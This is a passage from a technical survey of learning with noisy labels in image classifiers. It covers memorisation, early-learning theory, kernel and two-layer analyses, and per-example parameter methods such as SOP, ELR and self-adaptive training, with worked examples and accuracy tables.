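A network can also stop outputting a wrong label while still storing information about it. Suppose it predicts "horse" for every dog mislabelled "cat" and "frog" for every dog mislabelled "truck". None of these predictions matches the wrong label, but anyone who knew the pattern could work out the label from the prediction.

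Baygorrea and Gomes describe a measure that would detect this. It measures how much a network's prediction reveals about the given label to someone who already knows the true label. It ranges from 0, if the prediction reveals nothing more, to 1, if it reveals the given label completely. The network in the example would score 1, even though it repeats none of the wrong labels.

In 89 training runs on MNIST, the measure rose with the share of wrong labels that the networks repeated. It stayed near zero on new pictures with freshly drawn wrong labels, as expected, because the networks could not have memorised those labels. Once the researchers had corrected the simpler measure for accidental matches, this one added little to it in practice. They tested only multilayer perceptrons, on MNIST and a similar set of clothing pictures.

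Harutyunyan (2023), in *On Information Captured by Neural Networks*, measures how much a network's weights reveal about the labels it was trained on to someone who already has the images. He proved that a network whose weights contain little of this information must disagree with at least a certain share of the noisy training labels. This suggests limiting the information during training. One of his methods does so by updating the classifier with gradients predicted without access to the labels.

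### Rare pictures with correct labels

Removing the picture-specific neurons in the CIFAR-10 experiment also made the network misclassify about 9% of the 45,000 training pictures that had kept their original labels, or roughly 4,100. Maini and colleagues found that most of these were unusual, ambiguous or already mislabelled in the original dataset, though forgetting the unusual ones may still be a loss.

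In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Vitaly Feldman explained why memorising labels can help a network. Large datasets often have a long tail, meaning that many of their examples belong to rare types. Suppose the training set contains one correctly labelled picture of a hairless dog. If the network has learned that dogs have fur, it may have to memorise the label to get this picture right. Doing so could help it recognise other hairless dogs.

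Feldman counts a label as memorised if a network predicts it after training on the picture, but would be unlikely to do so if that picture had been left out. This definition covers the hairless dog as well as a dog labelled cat. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), which tests the theory, adds that useful rare examples can be statistically indistinguishable from mislabelled ones. To benefit from the rare examples, a learner therefore has to fit some wrong labels too.

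A 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, reports that experiments on images and text have supported Feldman's theory. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory, arguing that memorising rare examples can also help a network handle new combinations of rare features.

Whether memorisation helps overall should depend on how many of the odd-looking training pictures are rare but correctly labelled and how many are mislabelled. When Maini and colleagues removed the picture-specific neurons from a CIFAR-10 network trained with 10% label noise, test accuracy rose by 3.4 points, so the benefit of forgetting wrong labels apparently outweighed the loss of rare examples.

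Schoepf and colleagues corrupted only 2% of the training pictures, and their network with example-tied dropout was 1.9 points less accurate than a separately trained ordinary network of the same size. That fits Feldman's argument, but they attribute the lower accuracy to testing the network without some of the neurons it had trained with. Maini and colleagues measured their 3.4-point gain by comparing one network before and after removing neurons, so it doesn't show that example-tied dropout beats ordinary training.

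## Mathematical accounts of why content can outweigh the label

A large network has enough weights to fit any set of labels, so its capacity can't explain why it usually predicts the true class of a mislabelled picture before it learns the wrong label. Mathematical explanations come from linear classifiers, networks with one hidden layer, and kernel methods (which make predictions from the similarities between pictures), because these models are simple enough to analyse throughout training. Most of the explanations depend on how gradients from different pictures add up or cancel.

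### Why correct labels add up

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pictures, half of dogs and half of cats, annotators mislabelled 200 at random. Each picture consists of a shared feature, which is positive for every dog and negative for every cat, and incidental details that no other picture has. A linear classifier multiplies each of these by a weight and adds up the results. It classifies the picture as a dog if the total is positive and as a cat if it is negative.

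Before training, the classifier gives both classes a probability of 0.5, so each label pulls on the weights with a strength of 0.5. The 800 correct labels all pull the shared feature's weight in the same direction, because a dog labelled "dog" and a cat labelled "cat" are evidence for the same rule. The 200 wrong labels pull it the other way, leaving a net pull of 400 − 100 = 300 towards the true classes. The weights for one picture's incidental details get a pull of only 0.5, from that picture's label.

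A feature's size affects both how far its weight moves and how much that weight then adds to the score, so the feature's effect depends on its squared size. After one training step, the shared feature moves a mislabelled dog's score towards "dog" by 300 times the feature's squared size, while the dog's own details move it towards "cat" by 0.5 times their squared size. The classifier therefore predicts "dog" unless the squared size of the details is more than 600 times that of the shared feature.

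In real pictures, incidental details overlap slightly, so each label also affects the scores of unrelated pictures. These effects have random signs and largely cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of pictures, while the effect on the shared feature grows in proportion to the number.

The advantage of the correct labels shrinks as the classifier improves. As with the twenty dogs in the first section, the pulls on the shared feature balance once the predicted probabilities match the label frequencies, here 0.8 for the true class. The pulls on incidental details don't cancel, because each picture has its own details. Further training therefore fits the wrong labels one by one, and each pulls four times as hard as a correct label.

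### A linear model with two phases

Liu and colleagues proved a version of this argument for a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy loss. Their data form two round, high-dimensional clouds of points, one per class, with centres two units apart. The spread in each dimension is small, but there are so many dimensions that a typical point is much farther from its own centre than the centres are from each other. The direction between the centres is the shared feature, and all other directions are incidental. The researchers replace a fixed share of the labels with coin flips, so about half of the replacements are wrong.

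"Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels" proves that, with enough data and dimensions, training a linear classifier on two classes almost certainly goes through two phases. In the first, the gradient points largely along the line between the class centres, and accuracy on the mislabelled examples rises above its starting level. Meanwhile, correctly labelled examples contribute less and less to the gradient, and mislabelled ones contribute more. If training continues indefinitely, the classifier memorises every wrong label, because the examples also differ in enough incidental directions for it to fit them all.

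The theorem requires slightly fewer dimensions than examples. If 20% of the labels are wrong, there must be between 80% and 100% as many dimensions as examples. For the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, that means at least 40,000 dimensions. Each picture consists of only 3,072 numbers, so the theorem doesn't cover a linear classifier trained on the raw pixels.

The informal version of the theorem guarantees that accuracy on mislabelled examples improves, but not that it becomes high. It doesn't cover deep networks, but Liu and colleagues showed that wrong labels enter their gradient in the same way, which makes similar behaviour plausible but doesn't prove it.

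### Pictures that form clusters

Images in a real class rarely form a single cluster. Dogs, for example, include both huskies and terriers. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, therefore allow each class to contain several clusters. Every input lies close to the centre of its cluster and shares its true class with the rest of the cluster. The wrong labels need not be random, but they can make up only a limited share of each cluster.

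Li and colleagues analysed a network with one hidden layer that outputs a single number. Each class has its own label value between −1 and 1, and training changes only the first layer of weights to minimise the squared error between the output and the label. They proved that if training stops at the right point, the network almost certainly predicts the true class of every input near a cluster centre, including all the mislabelled training examples. The number of steps needed grows at most in proportion to the number of clusters.

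This guarantee requires compact, distinct clusters and a sufficiently wide network. The share of wrong labels in each cluster must also be at most one-eighth of the smallest gap between two class values. With two classes, at −1 and 1, the gap is 2 and the limit is 25%. If a quarter of the labels in a cluster at −1 are wrong, the average label is −0.5, which is still closer to −1 than to 1.

With ten evenly spaced classes, the limit falls to 2.8%, partly because a few labels from the far end of the scale can pull the average towards a neighbouring class. Ordinary classifiers avoid this problem because they have a separate output for each class. In the researchers' MNIST experiment, a four-layer network tolerated far more noise than the theorem covers. They replaced half the training labels at random and stopped training early, and the network still predicted the original label for nearly 100%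 of the training pictures.

The proof depends on the difference between weight changes that shift the network's predictions for a whole cluster together and those that separate one picture from others that look almost the same. Gradient descent makes the first kind of change quickly, and that is enough to learn the true classes. Fitting scattered wrong labels mostly requires the second kind, which gradient descent makes slowly.

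Li and colleagues looked for this structure in a network trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of airplanes and automobiles. They split the effects that weight changes can have on the 10,000 predictions into independent patterns. Only 10 to 20 of these patterns were more than a tenth as strong as the strongest one. The result was similar before and after training.

They also proved that fitting different labels to two very similar inputs requires the weights to move far from their starting values, by at least a distance roughly proportional to the gap between the labels divided by the distance between the inputs. This helps explain why early stopping prevents memorisation. The result doesn't prove that memorising wrong labels makes a network less accurate on new pictures, or show how to find the right stopping point when the clusters are unknown.

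### Shallow networks that get worse with training

Two 2025 analyses follow two-layer networks until they fit the noise, and both find that predictions on new data eventually get worse. In *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, a convolutional network learns to tell two classes of pictures apart. Each picture has one patch containing a class signal and another containing random noise. The signal, added up over all the training pictures, is about as strong as the noise in a single picture, so neither is negligible.

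In the first stage of training, the network predicts the true class of every training image, including the mislabelled ones. Every correct label then has a loss of at most 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), and every wrong label has a loss of at least that much. In this model, a threshold on the loss would therefore find all the labelling errors.

By the time the training loss is close to zero, the network has memorised a substantial share of the wrong labels, and its error rate on test pictures is at least half the noise rate of the less noisy class. If 20% of the labels in each class are wrong, the network misclassifies at least 10% of test pictures. Without label noise, the test error in the same model can stay small to the end of training.

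This result depends on an unusual test set, in which each picture combines a class signal, a noise patch copied from a random training picture, and some fresh noise. The copied patches represent backgrounds that appear in both training and test pictures. If a test picture of a dog contains the background of a training dog labelled "cat", the network may reproduce the wrong label. The proof uses this overlap, so it doesn't establish the same loss of accuracy on pictures with new backgrounds.

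Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, study networks that predict a number instead of a class. The noise is a random amount added to each training value. They use an approximation from statistical physics to describe very large networks, and support it with two simpler results that they prove.

Early in training, Montanari and Urbani's network learns the features that determine the true values, and its training and test errors fall together. The test error then stays roughly constant for a long period while the training error slowly declines. Finally, the network fits the noise exactly and its test error rises to that of a method that never learned the features, an effect they call "feature unlearning". The overfitting starts later in wider networks, after a training time roughly proportional to the number of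 hidden neurons.

### When training to the end is best

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová used a kernel model to find out whether this late decline is inevitable. Large networks in their CIFAR-10 experiments had stayed accurate while fitting random labels. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two pictures are. To score a new picture, the model multiplies its similarity to each training picture by a learned coefficient and adds the results. Training changes the coefficients but not the similarity measure.

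The analysis uses random points on a high-dimensional sphere as inputs. Most labels follow a single linear rule, but a share ε are assigned at random, with equal odds for each of the two classes. About half of these random labels match the rule by chance, so the noise rate is ε/2.

The kernel depends only on the overlap between two inputs, which is 1 for an input and itself but close to zero for two different inputs. Near zero, any smooth kernel is almost a straight line. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová show that, for large datasets, the table of similarities between training inputs can therefore be replaced in the error calculations by a simpler one, called the effective kernel:

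K_eff = μ₁² C + μ⋆² I

C is the table of overlaps between the training inputs, and I is a table with 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. μ₁² is the slope of the kernel at zero overlap, and μ⋆² is how much more similar an input is to itself than a straight line with that slope would give.

The first part of the effective kernel lets each label affect the predictions for other inputs, which is how the model learns the shared rule. The second part acts only between a training input and itself, so it can help fit a random label without adding directly to the predictions for new inputs, much as a per-example parameter can.

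The balance between the two parts determines whether early stopping helps. The lowest test error comes before the end of training exactly when

μ₁/μ⋆ > c(ε), where c(ε) = [π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1]^(−1/2)

The square of the threshold c(ε) is the share of the variation in the labels that a linear score can explain, divided by the share it can't. Adding random labels lowers the threshold, so early stopping helps with more kernels. If 10% of the labels are random, the threshold is about 1.03.

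| μ₁/μ⋆ with 10% random labels | Test error during training | Best time to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1.03 | Falls, then rises | Before the end |
| Below 1.03 | Falls throughout, but ends above the lowest possible error | At the end |
| Exactly 1.03 | Falls throughout and ends at the lowest possible error | At the end |

The "lowest possible error" is the minimum over all kernels of this type and all stopping times. At the boundary, the model reaches this minimum while fitting every training label exactly, including the random ones.

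Above the boundary, the individual part is too weak to absorb enough of the randomness, so the shared part has to fit more of it, which distorts predictions for new inputs. The distortion is worst in directions where the data vary least. Training fits those directions last, so stopping early avoids some of the damage. Below the boundary, the individual part also absorbs too much of the useful information in the labels, so the model learns the rule less well.

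For a kernel with a ratio of about 0.73, the boundary lies at 26.3% random labels, or a noise rate of about 13%. Early stopping beats training to the end only above that boundary. The number of training examples affects the benefit of stopping early, but not the position of the boundary. The researchers' contour lines for this kernel mark benefits of 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points, so stopping at exactly the right time may matter little.

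A kernel above the boundary can also reach the lowest possible error if training suitably penalizes complex solutions, but it then no longer fits every label exactly. Early stopping without this penalty never quite reaches that error.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also tried several kernels on CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs, with randomly labelled automobiles added. Some kernels lost accuracy late in training, while others lost little or none. The kernels that gained little from early stopping were not necessarily the most accurate. The researchers chose these kernels to illustrate the different patterns, so the results don't show how common each pattern is. The theory also doesn't establish whether deep networks learn a representation with a similarly favourable balance.

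### Benign overfitting

Overfitting is benign if a model fits every training label, including the wrong ones, but still predicts well on new data, even if it was more accurate earlier in training. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's result at the boundary is stronger, because stopping training earlier would not have improved the model.

Whether overfitting is benign depends partly on how strong the class signal is compared with the incidental details. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies a two-layer network whose training labels are all correct. When the signal is weak enough, ordinary training fits the incidental details instead, and test error stays at 24% or more even as the training loss approaches zero.

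In the same setting, they proved that randomly flipping a small share of the labels at every training step can make the test error very small. The flips are redrawn at each step, so an image with a wrong label at one step usually has its correct label at the next, and the network has no fixed error to memorise. The result therefore does not mean that labelling errors stored in a dataset are helpful.

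The 2025 analyses favour early stopping, while the kernel analysis sometimes favours training to the end. Signal strength and the way a model represents its inputs can explain this difference. In *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, test images reuse backgrounds from the training set, so memorised errors affect them directly. In the kernel analysis, test inputs are new and overlap only slightly with any training input.

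Montanari and Urbani's network can also lose useful features as its weights change, whereas a kernel's similarity measure is fixed. Montanari and Urbani measure the squared error of a predicted number, while Boncoraglio and Zdeborová count only wrong classes, and a prediction can become numerically less accurate without changing class. In the kernel analysis, too, early stopping is best above the boundary. The analysis disproves only the general claim that fitting random labels must eventually reduce accuracy.

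### Using random labels to bound the error on new pictures

Researchers can also add random labels to estimate how well a classifier will do on new pictures. *RATT* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2021) trains a classifier on a correctly labelled dataset and a smaller set of randomly labelled pictures, then measures the classifier's error on each set.

With two classes, a classifier gets a mislabelled picture wrong exactly when it predicts the wrong label. Training on wrong labels should make the classifier predict them at least as often as it would predict wrong labels for new pictures. The share of wrong training labels it predicts is therefore an upper limit on its error rate for new pictures, apart from a margin for chance.

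Nobody needs to know which of the random labels are wrong. About half are correct by chance, and the classifier's error on those should be close to its error on the correctly labelled dataset. This gives the bound

error on new pictures ≤ error on correct labels + 1 − 2 × error on random labels + margin for chance

Suppose a classifier gets 2% of the correctly labelled pictures wrong and disagrees with 48% of the random labels. Its error on new pictures is then at most 2% + 100% − 96% = 6%, plus the margin, which shrinks as the number of randomly labelled pictures grows. If the classifier has memorised every label, both training errors are zero and the bound is 100%. A bound of 100% does not constrain its accuracy, which may still be high if the overfitting is benign.

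Garg and colleagues proved the bound for classifiers that make the fewest possible training errors, and a similar one for linear models trained by gradient descent, provided that removing one training example has little effect on average. For deep networks, they have to assume that the error on mislabelled training pictures exceeds the error on new mislabelled pictures by at most the margin. They can use early learning when it occurs, but they don't prove that it will.

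The experiments with ten classes used a version of the bound for more than two classes. Without the margin, this bound predicted an accuracy of at least 76.4% for a residual network on CIFAR-10, and the measured accuracy was 88.9%. For a multilayer perceptron on MNIST, the figures were 93.1% and 97.4%. But the margin in these experiments was 30.7 percentage points, and subtracting it leaves a formal guarantee of only about 46% for the CIFAR-10 network.

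The random labels also lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 3.4 points, from the 92.3% it could reach when trained only on the correctly labelled pictures.

### Where image-dependent errors break the proofs

The proofs of early learning all require a shared pattern strong enough to stand out from incidental details, and correct labels that outweigh wrong ones among images the model treats as similar. All except the clustering theorem also assume that labelling errors occur at random within each class.

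Image-dependent noise breaks the assumption of randomness by definition, and it can also break the other two conditions. Annotators often mislabel pictures in which the class is hard to see, so the shared pattern may be weakest in the mislabelled pictures. When similar pictures receive the same wrong label, their gradients add up instead of cancelling.

In the earlier example, annotators label every husky as a wolf. If the dataset has 500 wolves and 500 dogs, 50 of them huskies, then at the start of training the feature that separates dogs from wolves in general receives a net pull of 475 − 25 = 450 towards the true classes. But any feature that only huskies have receives a pull of 25 towards "wolf", 50 times the pull on the incidental details of a single picture. The classifier may still call huskies dogs at first, but it will learn to call them wolves much sooner than it would memorise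 50 unrelated label errors.

This fits the MNIST experiments with image-dependent noise described earlier, in which test accuracy began to fall very early in training. The clustering theorem doesn't cover the husky example either. If huskies form their own cluster, 100% of the labels in that cluster are wrong, far above the theorem's 25% limit for two classes, even though only 5% of labels in the whole dataset are wrong.

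The clustering theorem can still cover milder cases of image-dependent noise. If blurry dogs form a compact cluster and annotators mislabel 20% of them, the share of errors is below the two-class limit, and it doesn't matter which ones they mislabel. The theorem then applies if its other conditions on the clusters and the network hold.

The bound from random labels doesn't depend on how errors arose in the rest of the dataset, because the researchers assign the random labels themselves. But if the supposedly correct labels contain natural errors, the bound applies to how often the classifier disagrees with the labels the same annotators would give to new pictures. If those annotators label huskies as wolves, a classifier that does the same would count as correct.

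## Per-example parameters: proofs and tests

In Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's kernel model, the part of the kernel that links each training image only to itself can fit a random label without directly changing other predictions. Per-example parameters deliberately add such a link, but only during training.

### Shift parameters in logistic regression

Tibshirani (2013), in *Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters*, added one number per training example to logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes. She and Owen had done the same for linear regression in 2011. Ordinary logistic regression converts a weighted sum of features, θᵀx, into the probability of the positive class. Tibshirani's version includes a shift γᵢ for example i:

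probability that example i is positive = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵀxᵢ + γᵢ))

Training maximises the log probability of the given labels, minus a penalty of λ|γᵢ| for each example. The penalty reflects the assumption that most labels are correct and need no shift.

Increasing a shift improves the fit at a rate equal to the gap between the given label and the predicted probability, while the penalty rises at a constant rate λ. A shift therefore stays at exactly zero if the gap is below λ. Otherwise it grows until the gap has shrunk to λ, so no example's pull on the classifier exceeds λ. With λ = 0.05, the dog labelled cat would get a shift of 5.9 towards cat, the same as in the first section.

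The shifts are equivalent to extra features, each equal to 1 for one training example and 0 for all others. Standard software can therefore train the model. These features are all 0 for new examples, so the classifier predicts using only θ.

Tibshirani simulated 500 training examples and flipped 30% of the labels in one class. The shifts raised accuracy from 80.4% to 84.2%. When no labels were wrong, accuracy was about 96.6% with or without the shifts, and almost all of them stayed at zero. Tibshirani also tested the method on gene measurements from 62 colon tissue samples, nine of which were probably mislabelled. Seven shifts were non-zero, all for suspect samples and all in the right direction.

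A deep network could memorise the wrong labels while leaving all the shifts at zero, so whether the shifts help depends on which of the many possible solutions training reaches.

### Auxiliary variables and kernel ridge regression

Hu and colleagues proved which solution training finds in very wide networks. The number that they add to the network's output f(xᵢ) is λbᵢ, where bᵢ is the trainable auxiliary variable and λ is a fixed constant. For a network with a single output, training minimises

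½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) + λbᵢ − ỹᵢ)²

where ỹᵢ is the given label. Nothing in this loss penalises a large bᵢ.

At each step, the remaining error on a picture changes both its variable and the network's weights. The variable therefore accumulates the errors that have moved the weights. Hu and colleagues used this to eliminate the variables from the equations. The resulting weight update is the same as in training without the variables but with a penalty of (λ²/2)‖θ − θ(0)‖², which discourages the weights from moving far from their starting values θ(0).

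The equivalence holds at every step if the network is wide enough for its outputs to change almost linearly with its weights. Its initial outputs must also be close to zero. For a new picture x, the trained network then outputs

f(x) = k(x, X)(K + λ²I)⁻¹ỹ

K contains the similarities between all pairs of training pictures, and k(x, X) contains the similarities between the new picture and each training picture. This formula is kernel ridge regression, a much older method. Without auxiliary variables, the λ² term disappears and the network fits every given label exactly. In Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's model, the λ² term would strengthen the part of the kernel that links each training picture to itself.

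Hu and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the error rate for new pictures. With two classes and a noise rate p, one main term of this limit grows with λ and with the difficulty of fitting the true labels. Another is roughly proportional to √p / (λ(1 − 2p)), so it shrinks as λ grows but becomes very large as p approaches 50%. If the true labels are easy enough to fit, increasing λ slowly with the number of pictures makes both terms small. For more than two classes, the proof requires the plurality condition. It also assumes that errors occur at random within each class.

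In tests on CIFAR-10 with symmetric label noise, a ResNet-34 used squared-error loss and ten auxiliary variables per image, one for each class. The comparison network used the same loss without the variables, and its training stopped at its best validation accuracy.

| Noise rate | Early stopping | Auxiliary variables, last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| 20% | 90.0% | 92.3% |
| 40% | 85.9% | 88.9% |
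| 60% | 78.7% | 83.9% |

With cross-entropy loss and 40% noise, the variables had a smaller advantage of 1.5 percentage points. With either loss, accuracy at the last epoch was close to the best epoch's, so developers would not need to work out when to stop training. The theory probably doesn't explain these results, because Hu and colleagues think the weights of their ResNet-34 moved too far for the linear approximation to hold.

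### Ten pictures and one wrong label

We can apply the formula to ten pictures of dogs, one of them labelled cat. The labels are +1 for dog and −1 for cat, and the sign of the output gives the prediction. Any two different pictures have a similarity of 1, and each picture has a similarity of 1 + c with itself, where c represents the incidental details that let the network single out one picture. In matrix form, K = 11ᵀ + cI, where 1 is the vector of ones.

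A new picture of a dog has a similarity of 1 to all ten. The nine labels of +1 and one of −1 add up to 8, so the formula gives the new picture an output of 8/(10 + c + λ²). For each training picture, the network's output is this shared value plus a fraction c/(c + λ²) of the distance from it to the given label. The auxiliary variable covers the rest of the distance.

With c = 0.5 and no auxiliary variables, the network's output for the mislabelled dog moves all the way from the shared value to the wrong label, −1. With auxiliary variables and λ² = 1, the shared value is 0.70, which is 1.70 away from the wrong label. The output moves a third of that distance, to +0.13, so the network predicts dog.

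If c = 1, the network covers half the distance and outputs −0.17, so it again predicts the wrong label. Raising λ² above about 1.6 would correct the prediction. But if c is 8 or more, no value of λ is large enough, because the network can identify the picture too easily by its incidental details.

A new dog gets a positive output in all these cases, even without auxiliary variables. With c = 0.5, the variables lower its output slightly, from 0.76 to 0.70. In this example they correct the prediction for the mislabelled training picture but do not improve predictions for new ones.

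If six of the ten labels are wrong, the variables absorb more of the correct labels than of the wrong ones. With c = 0.5 and λ² = 1, they absorb 0.78 of each correct label and 0.55 of each wrong one, and the network outputs −0.17 for a new dog. If λ² exceeds 3.5, the network predicts cat even for the four correctly labelled dogs.

The example also shows why extra parameters need not worsen overfitting. For CIFAR-10, ten variables per picture add 500,000 parameters to a network that could already memorise every label. These variables can't affect new pictures directly. During training, either they or the network's weights can fit whatever is peculiar to one picture, and the more the variables fit, the less the weights have to memorise.

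### Sparse over-parameterisation

In the ten-picture example with one wrong label, c = 0.5 and λ² = 1, the variables also absorb 0.20 of each correct label. Liu, Zhu and colleagues designed variables that tend to stay near zero unless a label is hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. Their method, sparse over-parameterisation or SOP, replaces λbᵢ with the difference between two squares:

sᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²

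The gradient of a square is proportional to the number being squared, so uᵢ and vᵢ change in proportion to their current size and would never change if they started at zero. Liu, Zhu and colleagues start them at random values of around 10⁻⁸, so they stay negligible for a long time and then grow rapidly.

In a linear model trained in very small steps, uᵢ equals u₀e^(2αν), where u₀ is the starting value, ν is the total pull that the label has exerted so far, and α is the ratio of the variables' learning rate to the network's. uᵢ reaches 1 when ν reaches ln(1/u₀)/(2α), or about 9.2/α for a starting value of 10⁻⁸. By then uᵢ can account for a typical labelling error, so the label's pull fades.

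The total pull also determines how far a label has moved the network's weights, so this value roughly caps each label's influence. Doubling the learning-rate ratio halves the cap, and lowering the starting value from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶ doubles it. The variables also absorb correct labels if the cap is too low, but if it is too high, a flexible network can memorise a wrong label before the variable has grown.

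Liu, Zhu and colleagues proved that, as the starting values approach zero, training finds the solution that minimises

½‖θ‖² + cap × Σᵢ|sᵢ|

among all those that fit every given label, provided that training settles on a solution. This is the same kind of penalty on the variables that Tibshirani imposed explicitly. In SOP, it arises from the squares and their small starting values.

The table shows the results of applying both kinds of variable to the ten pictures with one wrong label, using c = 0.5. The last row comes from minimising the expression above with a cap of 0.5.

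| Method | Mislabelled dog | Correctly labelled dogs | New dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra variables | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Auxiliary variables, λ² = 1 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| SOP, cap of 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

SOP leaves the correct labels unchanged and raises the output for a new dog. But with a cap above about 3.5, its variables would stay at zero and the network would memorise the wrong label.

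### What the recovery theorem covers

Under stricter conditions, Liu, Zhu and colleagues proved that SOP finds exactly which labels are wrong and recovers the model that the correct labels came from. The guarantee holds for a suitable learning-rate ratio if

k²r < N/(4μ)

N is the number of training labels and k the number of wrong ones. The rank, r, is the number of independent patterns the model can produce across its N predictions. The coherence, μ, is 1 if these patterns are spread evenly over the pictures, and higher if some depend heavily on a single picture.

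For CIFAR-10, N is 50,000. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak found 10 to 20 strong patterns in a network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, so assuming r = 10 for all ten classes favours the theorem. With the most favourable coherence, μ = 1, k² must be below 1,250, so the theorem covers at most 35 wrong labels, or 0.07% of the dataset. In experiments, SOP reached 90% accuracy on new pictures after training with 20,000 wrong labels.

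The condition is also conservative in the ten-picture example. If c = 0, the pictures have no incidental details, so r and μ are both 1 and the theorem covers only one wrong label. Solving the minimisation directly shows that a suitable cap recovers the true labels exactly even when four of the ten given labels are wrong.

The low rank also rules out the main problem with deep networks, which is that they can fit arbitrary wrong labels. Liu, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a model limited to a few patterns can't do this. The theorem therefore shows that the variables can identify errors the model can't memorise, but not that they will absorb an error before a deep network memorises it.

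### SOP in practice and later variants

For ordinary classification, SOP adds u² to the network's probability for the given class, subtracts a separate v² from the probability of each other class, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the network gives the dog labelled cat probabilities of 0.95 for dog and 0.05 for cat. If u² has grown to 1 but v² is still 0, the pull on the network's scores falls from 0.95 to about 0.05. If the network is less confident, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the pull falls only from 0.60 to 0.17. v² has to cancel the probability of dog to remove the remaining pull.

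Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Coordinated Sparse Recovery of Label Noise* that SOP learns v much later than u and the network's weights. SOP updates v using only the network's top prediction, so v gets no useful signal while that prediction matches the wrong label. Meanwhile, the wrong label keeps influencing the network's training.

Yang and colleagues tested whether this delay does harm by recording the values of v during training on CIFAR-100 and replaying them with longer and longer delays. Test error rose with the delay. Their method multiplies the network's probabilities by a learned matrix before adding the noise variables. The matrix at first leaves the probabilities unchanged, then quickly shrinks them while v lags behind, which reduces the effect of wrong labels. All images share the matrix, so the method is no longer purely per-example.

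Developers can also combine SOP with information about how the labels arose, such as which annotator supplied each one. *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023) reports that combining SOP with TRAM++, a method that uses such information only during training, outperformed either method alone on every dataset tested.

Example-tied dropout and REM, the 2025 method described earlier, instead place the extra capacity inside the network, as neurons that they later remove.

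### Data parameters

The variables described so far add something to the output so that the combined model can fit a wrong label. Saxena and colleagues instead reduce the label's influence by dividing the picture's class scores by a learned number σ, known as a temperature. The gradient on each score becomes

(probability − label) / σ

Training also adjusts the temperature σ by gradient descent. The gradient for σ has the same sign as the labelled class's score minus the probability-weighted average score of the other classes. The temperature therefore rises when the labelled class scores below that average and falls when it scores above.

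For the dog image labelled cat, the model scores cat lower than dog, so the temperature rises. However high it goes, it can't make cat more probable than dog. The temperature only reduces the wrong label's influence, whereas an auxiliary variable can account for the label completely.

Each temperature starts at 1, and a penalty on the square of its logarithm discourages extreme values. If classes have parameters too, Saxena and colleagues add the class parameter to the image parameter. Each image has only one parameter, however many classes there are, so ImageNet requires 1.28 million, compared with 1.28 billion for a method that uses one auxiliary variable per image and class.

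Data parameters slightly improved accuracy even without added label errors. Using them for both images and classes raised accuracy from 80.1% to 80.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 70.3% to 71.0% on ImageNet. On a noisy dataset, Saxena and colleagues report a 14% improvement over the best earlier methods. When they made all the labels random, an ordinary network memorised them, but one with data parameters resisted doing so.

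### Targets built from past predictions

Another kind of per-example parameter stores the network's predictions for a picture from earlier epochs. *Self-Adaptive Training* (Huang, Zhang and Zhang, 2020) gives every picture a target, a list of class probabilities that starts as the given label. The target stays fixed for the first 60 epochs. After that, the method replaces it each epoch with 90% of the old target plus 10% of the network's current prediction.

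If the network keeps giving the dog labelled cat a 0.95 probability of being a dog, the target gives dog a higher probability than cat after eight of these updates. The target ends up close to the network's own prediction, and the wrong label stops influencing the weight updates.

Huang and colleagues also weight each picture by the largest probability in its target. The dog picture's weight falls from 1 to about 0.5 as the two classes become equally probable, then rises again as the probability of dog increases. The network therefore learns less from a picture while its label is in doubt.

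The method works only if the classifier still predicts the true label for most mislabelled pictures when the updates begin. Starting the updates after 60 epochs would have been too late for the ResNet-34 that Galatolo and colleagues trained, which had memorised almost all the wrong labels by epoch 50. Memorisation depends on the training settings, so developers may need to choose a different starting point for each task.

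Early-learning regularisation, or ELR, keeps the given label but adds an opposing force. Liu, Razavian and colleagues build each target entirely from a moving average of the network's predictions. They then minimise

cross-entropy loss + λ log(1 − p·t)

averaged over the pictures. Here p·t multiplies each predicted probability by the matching probability in the target and adds up the results. It is largest when both put nearly all their probability on the same class, so the added term rewards confident agreement with past predictions.

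For the dog labelled cat, suppose the prediction and the target both give dog 0.95. The added term contributes −0.45λ to the gradient on the dog score. With λ at about 2.1, this cancels the wrong label's +0.95. If the picture were correctly labelled, the total gradient would be −1.00, instead of −0.05 without the term. Correct labels therefore keep influencing the network after it has learned them, whereas in ordinary training the wrong labels would then dominate.

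### Results with injected errors

The table shows clean test accuracy for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise. "Cosine schedule" means the learning rate fell along a cosine curve instead of in steps. Self-adaptive training also used a cosine schedule.

| Method | 20% noise | 40% noise | 60% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary variables, squared loss | 92.3% | 88.9% | 83.9% | Not reported |
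| SOP | 93.2% | 90.1% | 86.8% | 68.3% |
| ELR | 91.2% | 89.2% | 86.1% | 73.9% |
| ELR, cosine schedule | 92.1% | 91.4% | 88.9% | 80.7% |
| Self-adaptive training | 94.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% | 78.6% |

All these methods did much better than plain cross-entropy training, which reached 82.7% accuracy at 40% noise and 59.3% at 80%. Their ranking is less certain, since changing only the learning-rate schedule raised ELR's accuracy by almost seven points at 80% noise.

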